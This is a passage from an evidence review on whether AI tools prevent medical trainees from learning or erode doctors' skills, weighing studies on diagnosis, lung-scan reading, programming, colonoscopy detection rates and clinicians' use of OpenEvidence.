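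*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls the distinction between performance and learning classical in psychology. Records of AI use mostly capture performance, because they show professionals using skills they already have, not whether beginners are acquiring any. In the *Nature* news article *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, describes a "very odd disconnect between performance and learning." He says people can do well by borrowing skills from the AI that they never develop themselves.

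A test of trainees' judgement needs to include correct AI advice as well as mistakes. A trainee who has become suspicious of all AI advice will reject more of the mistakes, but she will also reject good advice.

### Better answers in rheumatology

A German trial shows how easily good performance can be mistaken for learning. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave 68 medical students at Marburg University three vignettes of joint and immune diseases. Half used Google and other ordinary references. The other half first answered each case with the same references, then entered the case into ChatGPT-4o with a standard prompt and answered again.

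The students with ChatGPT chose the right leading diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the students without it and 71.6% for ChatGPT alone. The students with ChatGPT did better than the model alone by only six answers out of 102, but neither group of doctors in Everett's trial did better than the model they used.

Roemer and colleagues scored the diagnoses that students gave after reading ChatGPT's answer to the same case, so the trial did not measure whether anyone learned. A student who copied ChatGPT's first suggestion every time would have been right more than twice as often as the students without ChatGPT, but might have remembered none of the diagnoses the next day. To measure learning, the researchers would have had to give both groups further cases without ChatGPT.

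In one vignette, some students gave up a correct diagnosis after consulting ChatGPT. The patient was a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, which 25 of the 34 students in the ChatGPT group diagnosed correctly on their own. ChatGPT usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a disease that starts in childhood. Afterwards, only 18 students were right, and 13 gave the juvenile disease, which just one of them had proposed before. Two students asked ChatGPT about the age limit for the juvenile disease and kept their correct answer. All 34 had committed to a diagnosis before consulting ChatGPT, but few defended their answer as these two did.

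Before the students used ChatGPT, the more confident they were, the more often they were right. Afterwards, there was no such relationship.

### Medical students learning to read lung scans

*Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against a simple claim of never-skilling. It reports two randomised experiments at a large teaching hospital in China, with master's students in medical sciences who had no experience of diagnosing from scans. The students decided whether a nodule, a small spot in the lung, was cancer. The AI outlined the nodule, listed features such as its size and density, and estimated the probability of cancer.

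In the first experiment, 336 students attended a one-hour lecture and then a 25-minute workshop in which an instructor went through ten real cases. Half the students saw the AI's output for each case in the workshop, and the other half received similar information without it. All the students then judged 30 new scans, and half of each workshop group could see the AI's output for these. The researchers knew the right answers from tissue samples or, for harmless nodules, from three years without significant change.

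| AI in the workshop | AI during the 30 scans | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68% |
| Yes | No | 71% |
| No | Yes | 75% |
| Yes | Yes | 81% |

The students who scored 81% had AI during the test, and their score is close to what experienced radiologists achieve on comparable scans, which He and colleagues estimate at 78% to 93%. The difference between 71% and 68% is the result that bears on learning, because neither of those groups had AI during the test. It equals about one extra scan in 30 (95% confidence interval 0 to 6 percentage points).

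The students who had seen AI in the workshop were more often right when they diagnosed cancer, but the share of cancers they found was about 5 percentage points lower, a decline on the edge of statistical significance. Even the gain in accuracy when diagnosing cancer might not be good for patients, because missing a cancer is usually worse than raising a false alarm.

The second experiment produced a larger and cleaner effect. It had 240 new students in three groups, and every student judged 30 scans, the last 15 without AI. The first group had no AI at any point. The second saw AI output only in the workshop, and that output showed just the outline and the probability. The third had the full AI output for its first 15 scans.

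| AI before the unaided test | Correct on the last 15 scans |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| Outline and probability in the workshop | 82% |
| Full output on the first 15 scans | 88% |

When tested without the AI, students who had practised with it scored 10 percentage points higher than students who had never seen it (95% confidence interval 6 to 14), or one and a half more scans out of 15. They found more of the cancers and were more often right when they diagnosed one, so they had become better at telling cancers from harmless nodules, not just more cautious. This is evidence against the view that seeing an AI's answer prevents learning.

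### Why the AI taught them something

The AI may have helped mainly by giving students feedback on their judgements. The published procedure mentions no feedback on the practice scans from a teacher or a biopsy, so a student without AI may never have found out which of her 15 scans she had misjudged. A student with AI saw a probability beside each scan, and the AI was right about 25 of the 30. He et al. compare this to how algorithms learn from examples that people have labelled.

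On a ward, trainees learn of their mistakes from a senior doctor and from the patient's progress. If the students without AI had learned the true diagnosis after each scan, they might have improved as much as the others, or more. The experiment shows that practice with a fairly accurate AI can teach students more than practice without correction. This is useful because trainees often get no correction during their apprenticeship.

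The AI gave students a probability of cancer and an outline, but they still had to look at the scan and decide. A student who diagnosed cancer whenever the AI's probability was above 50% would have scored 83%. In the first experiment, students with AI during the test scored 75% or 81%, so they weren't simply copying it. He and colleagues think this effort separates their tool from an LLM whose text people can paste, but they acknowledge that they didn't measure how the students were thinking.

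Sorting nodules is also much narrower than diagnosing a patient. The students answered the same yes-or-no question 30 times, and random guessing would have got half the answers right. People can learn such a task from labelled examples, but reading a chatbot's differential diagnosis gives a trainee no practice at producing one.

The experiment was short, consisting of a lecture, a workshop and a set of scans, and students judged the unaided scans directly after the assisted ones. Beginners improve quickly with almost any guidance, as the expertise reversal effect would predict. Never-skilling is a worry about what happens over years, after the first easy gains, when a trainee could do the work alone but uses the tool anyway. The experiment also had no group that judged each scan before seeing the AI's output, so it can't show whether doing so would have taught students more.

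The workshop taught students to trust the AI more when it was right, but not to catch its errors. In the first experiment, those who had also seen AI in the workshop rejected its correct answers 16% of the time, compared with 23% for the others. They rejected its wrong answers about as often as the others did (65% compared with 67%).

He and his colleagues also looked at whether trainees who learn from the same AI make the same mistakes, which would make them less useful to each other as second opinions. They simulated panels of three students who decided by majority. In the second experiment, panels of students without AI experience were right 82% of the time, and would have been right 87% of the time if their members' errors had been independent. The figures were 93% and 96% for students who had practised with AI, and 86% and 92% for those who had seen it only in the workshop. Practice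 with the AI apparently didn't make the students' errors more alike. But the gaps differ by only a few percentage points, and the students who had practised were individually right 88% of the time, so they made fewer errors that could coincide.

### Programmers and school students who learned less

Two experiments outside medicine found the reverse. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python programming library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full correct code on request. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible, then quizzed them on the library, without AI.

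The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to check an AI's work. Developers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned.

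From screen recordings, the researchers sorted 24 of the developers with AI into six groups by how they had used it.

| Use of the AI | Developers | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% |
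| Began with questions, then left the coding to the AI | 4 | 35% |
| Had the AI check or fix their code again and again | 4 | 24% |

The 12 developers who asked the AI for explanations or asked it about concepts averaged about 69%, and the other 12 averaged about 33%. Anthropic rightly draws no causal conclusion, because the developers chose how to use the AI, and those who wanted to understand the library may have learned more however they used it. Even the higher-scoring group only did as well as the developers who had no AI.

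The two people with the highest scores got the AI's answer first and questioned it afterwards. Two people are too few to prove much, but their result suggests that learning depends on more than whether trainees answer before the AI does. A resident who reads a chatbot's differential and then spends ten minutes asking why a clot ranks above pneumonia may learn more than one who writes "pneumonia" only because the rule requires an answer first, then copies the chatbot's list.

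*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the larger experiment, which compared three ways of practising mathematics at a high school in Turkey. PsyPost reports that nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes took part in four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the term's curriculum. One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which, according to Knowledge at Wharton, used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

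When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than students who had never had AI. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the GPT Base students had used it as a "crutch" during practice. GPT Tutor, which gave hints, removed most of this harm, but students who had used it did only about as well alone as students who had practiced with a textbook.

The lung students learned more with AI than without it, while the programmers and school students learned no more, at best the same amount. This may be partly because the lung students had no other help. A programmer whose code fails gets an error message and a school student can look up a method in the textbook, but a beginner looking at an unlabelled scan has no such help. The tools also differed. ChatGPT could complete a whole mathematics problem or program, while the lung software could only offer an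 estimate. A medical student with a chatbot and a good supervisor looks more like the programmers than the lung students, because she has another source of correction and a tool that can do the whole task.

The comparison also has limits in the other direction. The programmers took their quiz minutes after the tasks, so nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted a month. More than half of them had at least seven years of coding experience, so they were learning one new library rather than a profession.

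### What people remember when they expect help

Memory research suggests one way a reliable tool could reduce learning. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) describes a brain-scanning study from University College London by Scarampi, Sachdeva, Tsai and Gilbert. Thirty-six young adults looked at sets of pictures. After each set, they learned that they should remember the pictures for a test, could forget them because no test would follow, or could "offload" them because the test would come with a reminder.

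The researchers trained a computer model to distinguish the brain activity of people told to remember pictures from that of people told to forget them. They then applied it to the offloading trials, in which people expected a reminder, and it classified 76% of those trials as forgetting. A trace of the pictures stayed detectable in people's brain activity until the test when they were told to remember, but faded until the model could no longer detect it when they expected a reminder. Because the model could only choose between remembering and forgetting, the 76% means that offloading looked more like forgetting than remembering, not that offloading and forgetting were the same.

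A resident who expects to have OpenEvidence on her phone for the rest of her career might likewise make less effort to remember how to tell a clot from pneumonia. But the participants only had to remember pictures for a short time, and they didn't use AI or have to work anything out. The London researchers see offloading as a sensible use of limited memory and don't know its long-term effects. They also suggest that the faint activity that remained may come from people remembering enough to check the reminder. If so, a doctor who offloads completely would remember nothing she could use to check the AI.

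People can perform worse after losing a tool even if they have learned. *Let it go*, a study of how people remember to do things later, discusses why they do worse when reminders they trust are unexpectedly withdrawn. They may have put less effort into remembering, but they may also have planned to use the reminder as a prompt, or the surprise may have disrupted their performance. Researchers who test trainees without AI should therefore tell them in advance that it will be unavailable and give them a little time to get used to working without it.

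### A year of supervised use

The experiments so far lasted from about an hour to a few lessons. *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) followed 372 medical students for longer, through 12 months of hospital placements at three Chinese universities. The students, supervised by senior doctors, used AI that reads scans and AI that suggests diagnoses from the patient's record. They filled in questionnaires at the start, after six months and at the end.

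Over the year, the students' average rating of their own "AI literacy" rose from 3.45 to 5.67 on a seven-point scale. This literacy includes recognising the AI's limits and explaining when its advice doesn't fit a patient. Their rating of their own critical thinking rose from 4.23 to 4.78. Students who reported using AI more at the start later rated their critical thinking higher than their earlier ratings would predict, by about a quarter of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of extra use.

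This is the only evidence here that covers months of clinical training, and it doesn't support the idea that AI inevitably makes students worse at reasoning. But it didn't test their reasoning. Students rated statements such as "I monitor my reasoning processes during diagnostic decision-making", and a student can agree more strongly each year without diagnosing any better. In the rheumatology trial, students also felt more confident after using ChatGPT, but the more confident students were no longer more likely to be right.

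The measure of AI use is also a problem because it covered both how often students used AI and how critically they evaluated its recommendations. Students who say they evaluate AI critically will probably also say they think critically, so part of the association is built into the questionnaire. Every student had supervision and access to AI, so the study can't show how much they would have improved in a year of hospital work without either.

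Yang and colleagues attribute 38% of the association between AI use and later critical thinking to the growth of AI literacy, but by their own estimates (0.142 out of a total of 0.237) the share would be 60%. The association through AI literacy was more than four times as strong among students who had more experience with technology and wanted to master the subject as among students low on both. If this reflects real learning, AI may most help students who would have done well anyway.

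In an editorial in the same journal, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) compare the study with a less encouraging trial of 111 preclinical students, in which correct AI explanations brought no improvement and misleading ones reduced accuracy. They call supervision the most obvious explanation for the difference, but suggest that how students engage with AI may matter more. Students in the first study worked through real patients, while those in the trial read ready-made explanations of exam questions.

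Supervision is a plausible explanation. Yang and colleagues point out that when a beginner and an AI disagree, the beginner may be unable to tell which of them is wrong. A senior doctor can tell her, which would provide the correction that the lung students seem to have got from the AI itself. But neither study compared supervised with unsupervised students. The studies also differed in length, in the students' experience and, most importantly, in what they measured. One asked students to rate their own thinking, while the other counted their correct answers. This difference in measures alone could produce a rise in one study and a fall in the other.

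### What a test of never-skilling would need

To find out whether AI stops trainees from acquiring a skill, researchers would have to decide at random who uses AI and how, because otherwise the keenest or weakest trainees may choose to use it most. Those assigned to AI would have to use it for months, because an afternoon is too short to show whether a skill that takes years to build is failing to develop. Then all the trainees would diagnose new patients without AI, preferably some weeks after they last used it.

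A trial of the rule about thinking first would need at least three groups: trainees who work without AI, trainees who read its answer first and trainees who record their own assessment before reading its answer. All of them should get the same feedback from senior doctors. Otherwise, trainees with AI might do better just because they were the only ones getting feedback, as may have happened with the lung scans. The final test should also include a set of AI answers, some of them wrong, since trainees could keep all of their own skill and still be poor at judging the AI's answers. Nonalgorithmic proposes a simpler study that would follow residents who consult AI first and test them on the same problems without it at the start and end of training. Without a comparison group, however, such a study could not separate the effect of AI from the improvement residents would presumably make anyway.

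Keeping trainees in their assigned group may be the hardest part of such a trial. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of participants in the group without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. The researchers solved this by switching to another recruitment platform and recording participants' screens for about an hour, but a hospital could not record a resident's phone for six months. A trial could instead change what the hospital's own AI displays, for instance by hiding its list of diagnoses from some trainees until they have entered a differential. Those trainees could still use ChatGPT on their phones.

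Researchers could also learn from tests that already ban AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) uses contests that prohibit AI to measure programmers' unaided skill. It finds that newer programmers practise differently from earlier ones, in a way consistent with AI use. Nobody assigned these programmers to use AI, so the pattern doesn't show that AI caused the change. Studies of experienced doctors who lose skill after AI arrives can't settle how AI affects trainees' learning either, because those doctors learned to diagnose before they had it.

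## Colonoscopy studies of doctors' skill after AI is introduced

Studies of experienced doctors can show whether their skills weaken once a tool does part of their work. Sánchez found direct evidence of this deskilling only in colonoscopy, where hospitals routinely count what doctors find.

In a colonoscopy, the doctor passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then draws it back slowly while looking for polyps (growths on the bowel wall). Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. They are easy to overlook, especially when flat or tiny. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* reports that doctors miss 20% to 26% of them in routine practice. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors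 with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

The AI draws a box around anything in the live video that looks like a polyp, and sometimes plays a sound. The doctor then decides whether it is one. The software can only mark what the camera shows, so the doctor still has to bring every part of the bowel wall into view.

### The fall in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced this kind of AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the software switched on or off automatically by date, so doctors had it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the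 introduction, while doctors were getting used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, on days without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, on days with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

In colonoscopies done without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points after AI was introduced (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. The number of advanced adenomas found, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after), but these were too rare for the study to detect a modest fall.

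Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on, perhaps because they were waiting for a box to appear. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a milder interpretation, "skill reallocation", in a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In their view, when a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and focus more on other parts, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They don't think this is harmful as long as doctors keep the skills they need when the AI fails.

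### Other explanations for the fall

Deskilling alone does not easily explain the detection rate on days with AI. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device raised detection by about 20%. A similar gain would have taken the Polish doctors from 28.4%, their rate without AI a few months earlier, to roughly 34%. Instead, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with AI. The drop from 28.4% to 25.3% could be due to chance. If it is real, either the doctors had become less careful even with AI on, or something else had lowered detection on all days.

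A change in the patients might explain the fall in the detection rate. Those examined without AI in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the estimated fall. The adjustment can't account for unrecorded differences, though, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

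The patients may well have differed in such ways, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity to examine patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. The increase probably overstates the extra work, since the study covered only diagnostic examinations and some of these replaced screening ones. But Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether the doctors had started to hurry.

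The fall also varied widely between centres. These rates, for examinations without AI, follow from the published counts:

| Centre | Before AI arrived | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Centre 3 had by far the highest rate before AI and the largest fall. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. That might explain why the rate fell furthest at Centre 3, but it is less convincing as a reason why rates fell at all four centres.

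The date determined whether AI was used, so doctors didn't choose which patients got it. This makes the comparison between days with and without AI fairly trustworthy, but the evidence for deskilling comes from comparing two non-randomised periods. The study also needed similar centres that went through the same months without AI, because detection rates can fall for unrelated reasons. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a later study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system. Detection rose by 4 percentage points at hospitals that adopted AI and fell slightly at those that did not, although that fall was much smaller than the 6-point fall in the earlier study.

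Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill within three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. The distinction hardly matters to a patient whose adenoma is missed, but it matters for training because doctors can correct a habit much faster than they can relearn a skill.

Lenharo wrote in June 2026 that the study shows "how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities". Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori were more cautious about their own work. In a reply to three letters, including one from van de Sande and colleagues, they called it "hypothesis-generating" and said that the field still had to find out whether the effect was real.

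### No clear change in Norway

Mori also co-wrote the Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which found no such fall. It followed 13 doctors at three clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies each, and seven were inexperienced, with between 100 and 1,000. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Together they did 5,013 examinations, and the researchers counted those in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

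| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| All | 29.7% | 31.5% | 30.0% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it. Their polyp detection rate was higher after AI was removed than at the start, mostly because the doctors who found the most polyps did a larger share of the later examinations. Once the researchers adjusted for who did each examination, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same before and after AI use (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), where a ratio below 1 means lower odds of finding a polyp after AI use. Three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better.

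Pedersen and colleagues fairly conclude that they observed neither deskilling nor upskilling, but their results don't rule out a moderate loss. The Polish study's adjusted odds ratio was 0.69, and its confidence interval (0.53 to 0.89) overlaps with the one for Norway's experienced doctors. A true odds ratio of 0.8, which in Norway would have meant a fall from 28% to about 24%, would fit both studies, so their results conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

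### Differences that could explain the results

Pedersen and colleagues emphasise that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided detection, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The effect may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish study is the better guide to ordinary practice, since few hospitals will remove a tool for months so that doctors can recover. A resident who has a chatbot on most days but not during a network failure is also more like the Polish doctors.

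The difference in what the two teams counted may matter as much. The Polish team counted adenomas of any size. The Norwegian team counted only polyps that the doctors themselves estimated to be at least 5 mm across, whether or not they were adenomas. Much of the AI's benefit comes from finding tiny adenomas. In an Italian-led trial that Sánchez reviews, for example, doctors found adenomas of 5 mm or less in 33.7% of patients with AI, compared with 26.5% without it. If doctors come to rely on AI mainly for these, the Norwegian measure would miss most of the loss of skill. That loss would also be less serious, because tiny adenomas seldom become dangerous.

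Norway's experienced doctors may also have been at little risk of losing skill, since they found no more polyps with AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them disliked the software and didn't use it effectively. A doctor who ignores the software's boxes still searches for polyps herself, so having the software shouldn't weaken her unaided skill. The Polish doctors found somewhat more on days with AI, but that difference was also small enough to be chance.

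The studies also used different software, and only the Polish one coincided with a national suspension of screening. The Norwegian result is more dependable because the team planned the study in advance and examined more patients per doctor. But neither study had a group that never used AI, so a gradual change in patients or working conditions could have hidden a loss of skill in Norway or produced an apparent loss in Poland.

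### Three years at a Japanese hospital

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed detection from 2021 to 2023 at one Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, half with AI and half without, after matching the two groups on patient characteristics. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part.

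Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced kept improving in rooms without it, and those who had found fewer showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, called this a "reassuring signal" but noted that the research team included developers of the AI and that the study had no beginners. (The editorial also says the Polish decline occurred especially among less experienced endoscopists, but every doctor in that study was highly experienced.) Doctors may also have improved through practice over the three years, which could have hidden some loss of skill caused by AI.

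In February 2026, Henry and East suggested in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that AI software draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. They cited the Japanese data, in which doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI and 16 in the rooms with it. Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the cancers averaged about 20 mm across, so doctors would hardly have needed AI to see them, and that the patients in the two groups had probably differed in ways the matching did not capture.

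This answer is plausible, but it weakens the study's reassuring result. If patients with more disease ended up in the rooms without AI, doctors there would have found more adenomas even if their skill had declined slightly. The reply says that studies of deskilling vary too much in length, participants and methods for definite conclusions.

### What the studies can say about trainees

Most of these doctors learned to search a bowel long before they had AI, so trainees might fare differently. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of randomised trials by Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026), found that AI helps trainees while it is on, but this doesn't show that they learn from it. An editorial on the American veterans' study, described in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*,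 warned that the help could become a crutch that hides a trainee's weaknesses until someone takes the AI away.

The seven inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian study are the closest to trainees in the three main studies. Their unaided detection didn't fall, but one might expect beginners to improve over the roughly 17 months that passed, on average, between their first and last phases. Perhaps AI slowed their learning, or perhaps they had little left to learn. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection levelled off after about 300 colonoscopies. Only a comparison with similar doctors who trained without AI could show whether AI slowed their learning. The last phase also had little data, because three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer. All seven had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so it can't show the effect of using AI from the start of training.

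Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, addressed that question more directly. They compared the later independent performance of endoscopists trained with AI and endoscopists trained conventionally. Those trained with AI did better on quality measures. This counts against a simple claim of never-skilling, but the study was retrospective and included only six people, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the difference.

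Searching for polyps also differs from diagnosing a breathless patient. An endoscopist can check a spot the software marks by looking at it, but Sánchez points out that checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. The endoscopist also still has to steer the camera and inspect the bowel wall. A resident who asks a chatbot for a differential can skip reasoning through the case, so she might lose more skill than the Polish doctors did. On the other hand, she can write down her own diagnosis before asking the chatbot, whereas colonoscopy software marks polyps while the doctor is still looking.

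## Usage records, surveys and first-hand accounts

The largest record of when clinicians choose to use a chatbot comes from OpenEvidence. In *Clinician Use of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Clinical Information Platform* (*JAMA*, 15 October 2026), Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues analysed about 271 million questions that 952,008 American clinicians had asked OpenEvidence since January 2024.

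### Who asks OpenEvidence, and about what

The records run to the end of June 2026. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that the platform's monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 in that time. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that the average active user went from asking 18 questions a month to 39.5, and that the share of users who returned the following month rose from about 70% to 90%.

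The habit is strongest early in a career. Clinicians with less than ten years in practice asked 43.4 questions a month, compared with 29.9 for those with 20 years or more. Nonalgorithmic gives the study's "use ratio", which compares a group's use of the platform with its share of the workforce. A ratio of 1 means that use is proportional to the group's size. The ratio was 2.54 for physicians within ten years of graduation and 1.84 for residents and fellows.

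Physicians in their first decade asked 61.8% of all physicians' questions, residents and fellows asked 27.2%, and those with at least 20 years' experience asked 16.5%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so the first two groups must overlap. Most residents graduated less than ten years ago. If they belong to the first group and still have the lower ratio, the heaviest users are probably doctors who have just finished training, possibly because they no longer have a senior colleague checking their work.

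Physicians who used the platform in a given month asked an average of 37.1 questions that month, according to Arab48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026). That is a little more than one a day, so the typical user can't be asking about every patient. Some residents may still do so, since this is only an average, and the records don't cover ChatGPT or any other tool.

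The researchers used an LLM to sort 38.8 million of the questions by purpose. Of the physicians' questions, 33.1% concerned treatment and management and only 13.9% diagnosis. If the same share holds for all 172.1 million questions from physicians, about 24 million were still about diagnosis. The low share could suggest that doctors mostly diagnose for themselves and ask for help afterwards, but some may also take their diagnostic puzzles elsewhere, as Rodman takes his to a general model.

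Doctors can also skip reasoning when they ask a chatbot about treatment. A resident who has correctly diagnosed a clot in the lung still has to consider the patient's kidney function, age and risk of bleeding before choosing a dose of blood thinner. If she asks the chatbot for the dose first, she gets no practice at weighing those factors. Most of the trials and experiments on the order of consultation tested diagnosis, which is a less common use than treatment.

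Doctors often asked about fields other than their own. The share of such questions ranged from 35% among cancer and blood specialists to 88% among emergency physicians. The emergency figure is probably high because the conditions treated in an emergency department, such as heart attacks and broken hips, also belong to other specialties. But about 70% of surgeons' questions were on non-surgical topics. *OpenEvidence : qui l'utilise, pour quelles questions et avec quels risques ?* (2026), from a French-language site on medical AI, points out that doctors are least able to check answers outside their own field, which makes automation bias more likely. Trainees are in a similar position even within their chosen specialty.

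According to the same article, an editorial that *JAMA* printed with the study warns that citing a reference doesn't prove that the AI read it correctly or that the reference applies to the patient. The editorial also asks, without answering, whether these summaries help young doctors learn or let them skip the effort that builds clinical reasoning.

Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, which supplied the data without patients' or users' identities but did not fund the research. The JAMA Network licenses its articles to the platform. These ties would matter more if the study had judged the quality of the answers, but the company still benefits from evidence that its product is widely used. The study's count of users is lower than the company's publicity suggests. Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors* summarises an NBC News report from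 May 2026 that put the number of American physicians using it at roughly 650,000. The researchers counted 556,200 over two and a half years.

These records don't show whether a doctor had reasoned about the case before asking the AI. If a resident describes a breathless 58-year-old woman with a swollen calf and requests a differential, the record would be the same whether the resident hadn't thought about the patient at all or had written down a list and withheld it from the AI.

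### What doctors report

Surveys reach doctors who use other tools, but their definition of "use" is broad. The American Medical Association's *AMA: AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026) reports that 81% of surveyed physicians said they used AI in their practices, up from 38% in the first survey in 2023. The most common uses were summarising medical research and documenting care. A physician who uses AI only to take notes during appointments counts as a user, even if she has never asked it for a diagnosis.

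Doximity, a professional network for American clinicians, got a lower figure when it surveyed 3,151 of its physician members between November 2025 and January 2026. According to TechTarget's *Survey: AI uptake highest among neurologists, GI physicians*, 63% were using AI in January, up from 47% the previous April. (The 63% seems to cover January alone, because only one of the specialties listed reached that level over the whole survey.) Asked about particular tasks, 35% of physicians said they used AI to search the literature, 29% to take notes by voice and 26% to write letters in support of patients. So for each of these tasks, many physicians who say they use AI do not use it, and none of the three is diagnosis.

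In the American Medical Association's survey, 88% of physicians were concerned about potential skill loss, "particularly among those with 10 years or less in practice". This could mean that newer doctors were the most concerned, or that doctors in general were most concerned about newer ones. The 88% figure measures concern rather than actual skill loss. More than three quarters of the physicians also believed that AI improves their ability to care for patients, which means that many must hold both views.

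Bagla and colleagues (2026) surveyed hospital physicians for the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* and found that they used AI mainly as a supplementary aid to decisions and preferred a tool made for medicine. This comes closer to showing whether doctors use AI as a second opinion, after forming their own, but it doesn't establish that order, because a doctor could read the AI's answer first and still regard it as a supplement to her own judgement.

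Some of the doctors NBC interviewed had clearly thought about the case before they asked the AI. One wanted to know whether a patient's dangerously low potassium was a normal side effect of a medicine, and another wanted to confirm that a suspected spinal fracture needed a CT scan rather than an X-ray. Kassel Galaty, an emergency physician, reported "usually" opening the papers the AI cites. These doctors were describing their own good habits to a reporter, and colleagues who copy the answer without checking it have less reason to volunteer. Others told NBC they feared that younger doctors and students might become too dependent on AI to reason through a diagnosis.

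### What students report

Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez collect several student surveys, most of which asked about use, attitudes or both.

| Country | Use | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Austria (438 students) | 80% had used AI for studies or assignments | 95% supported AI in medical education |
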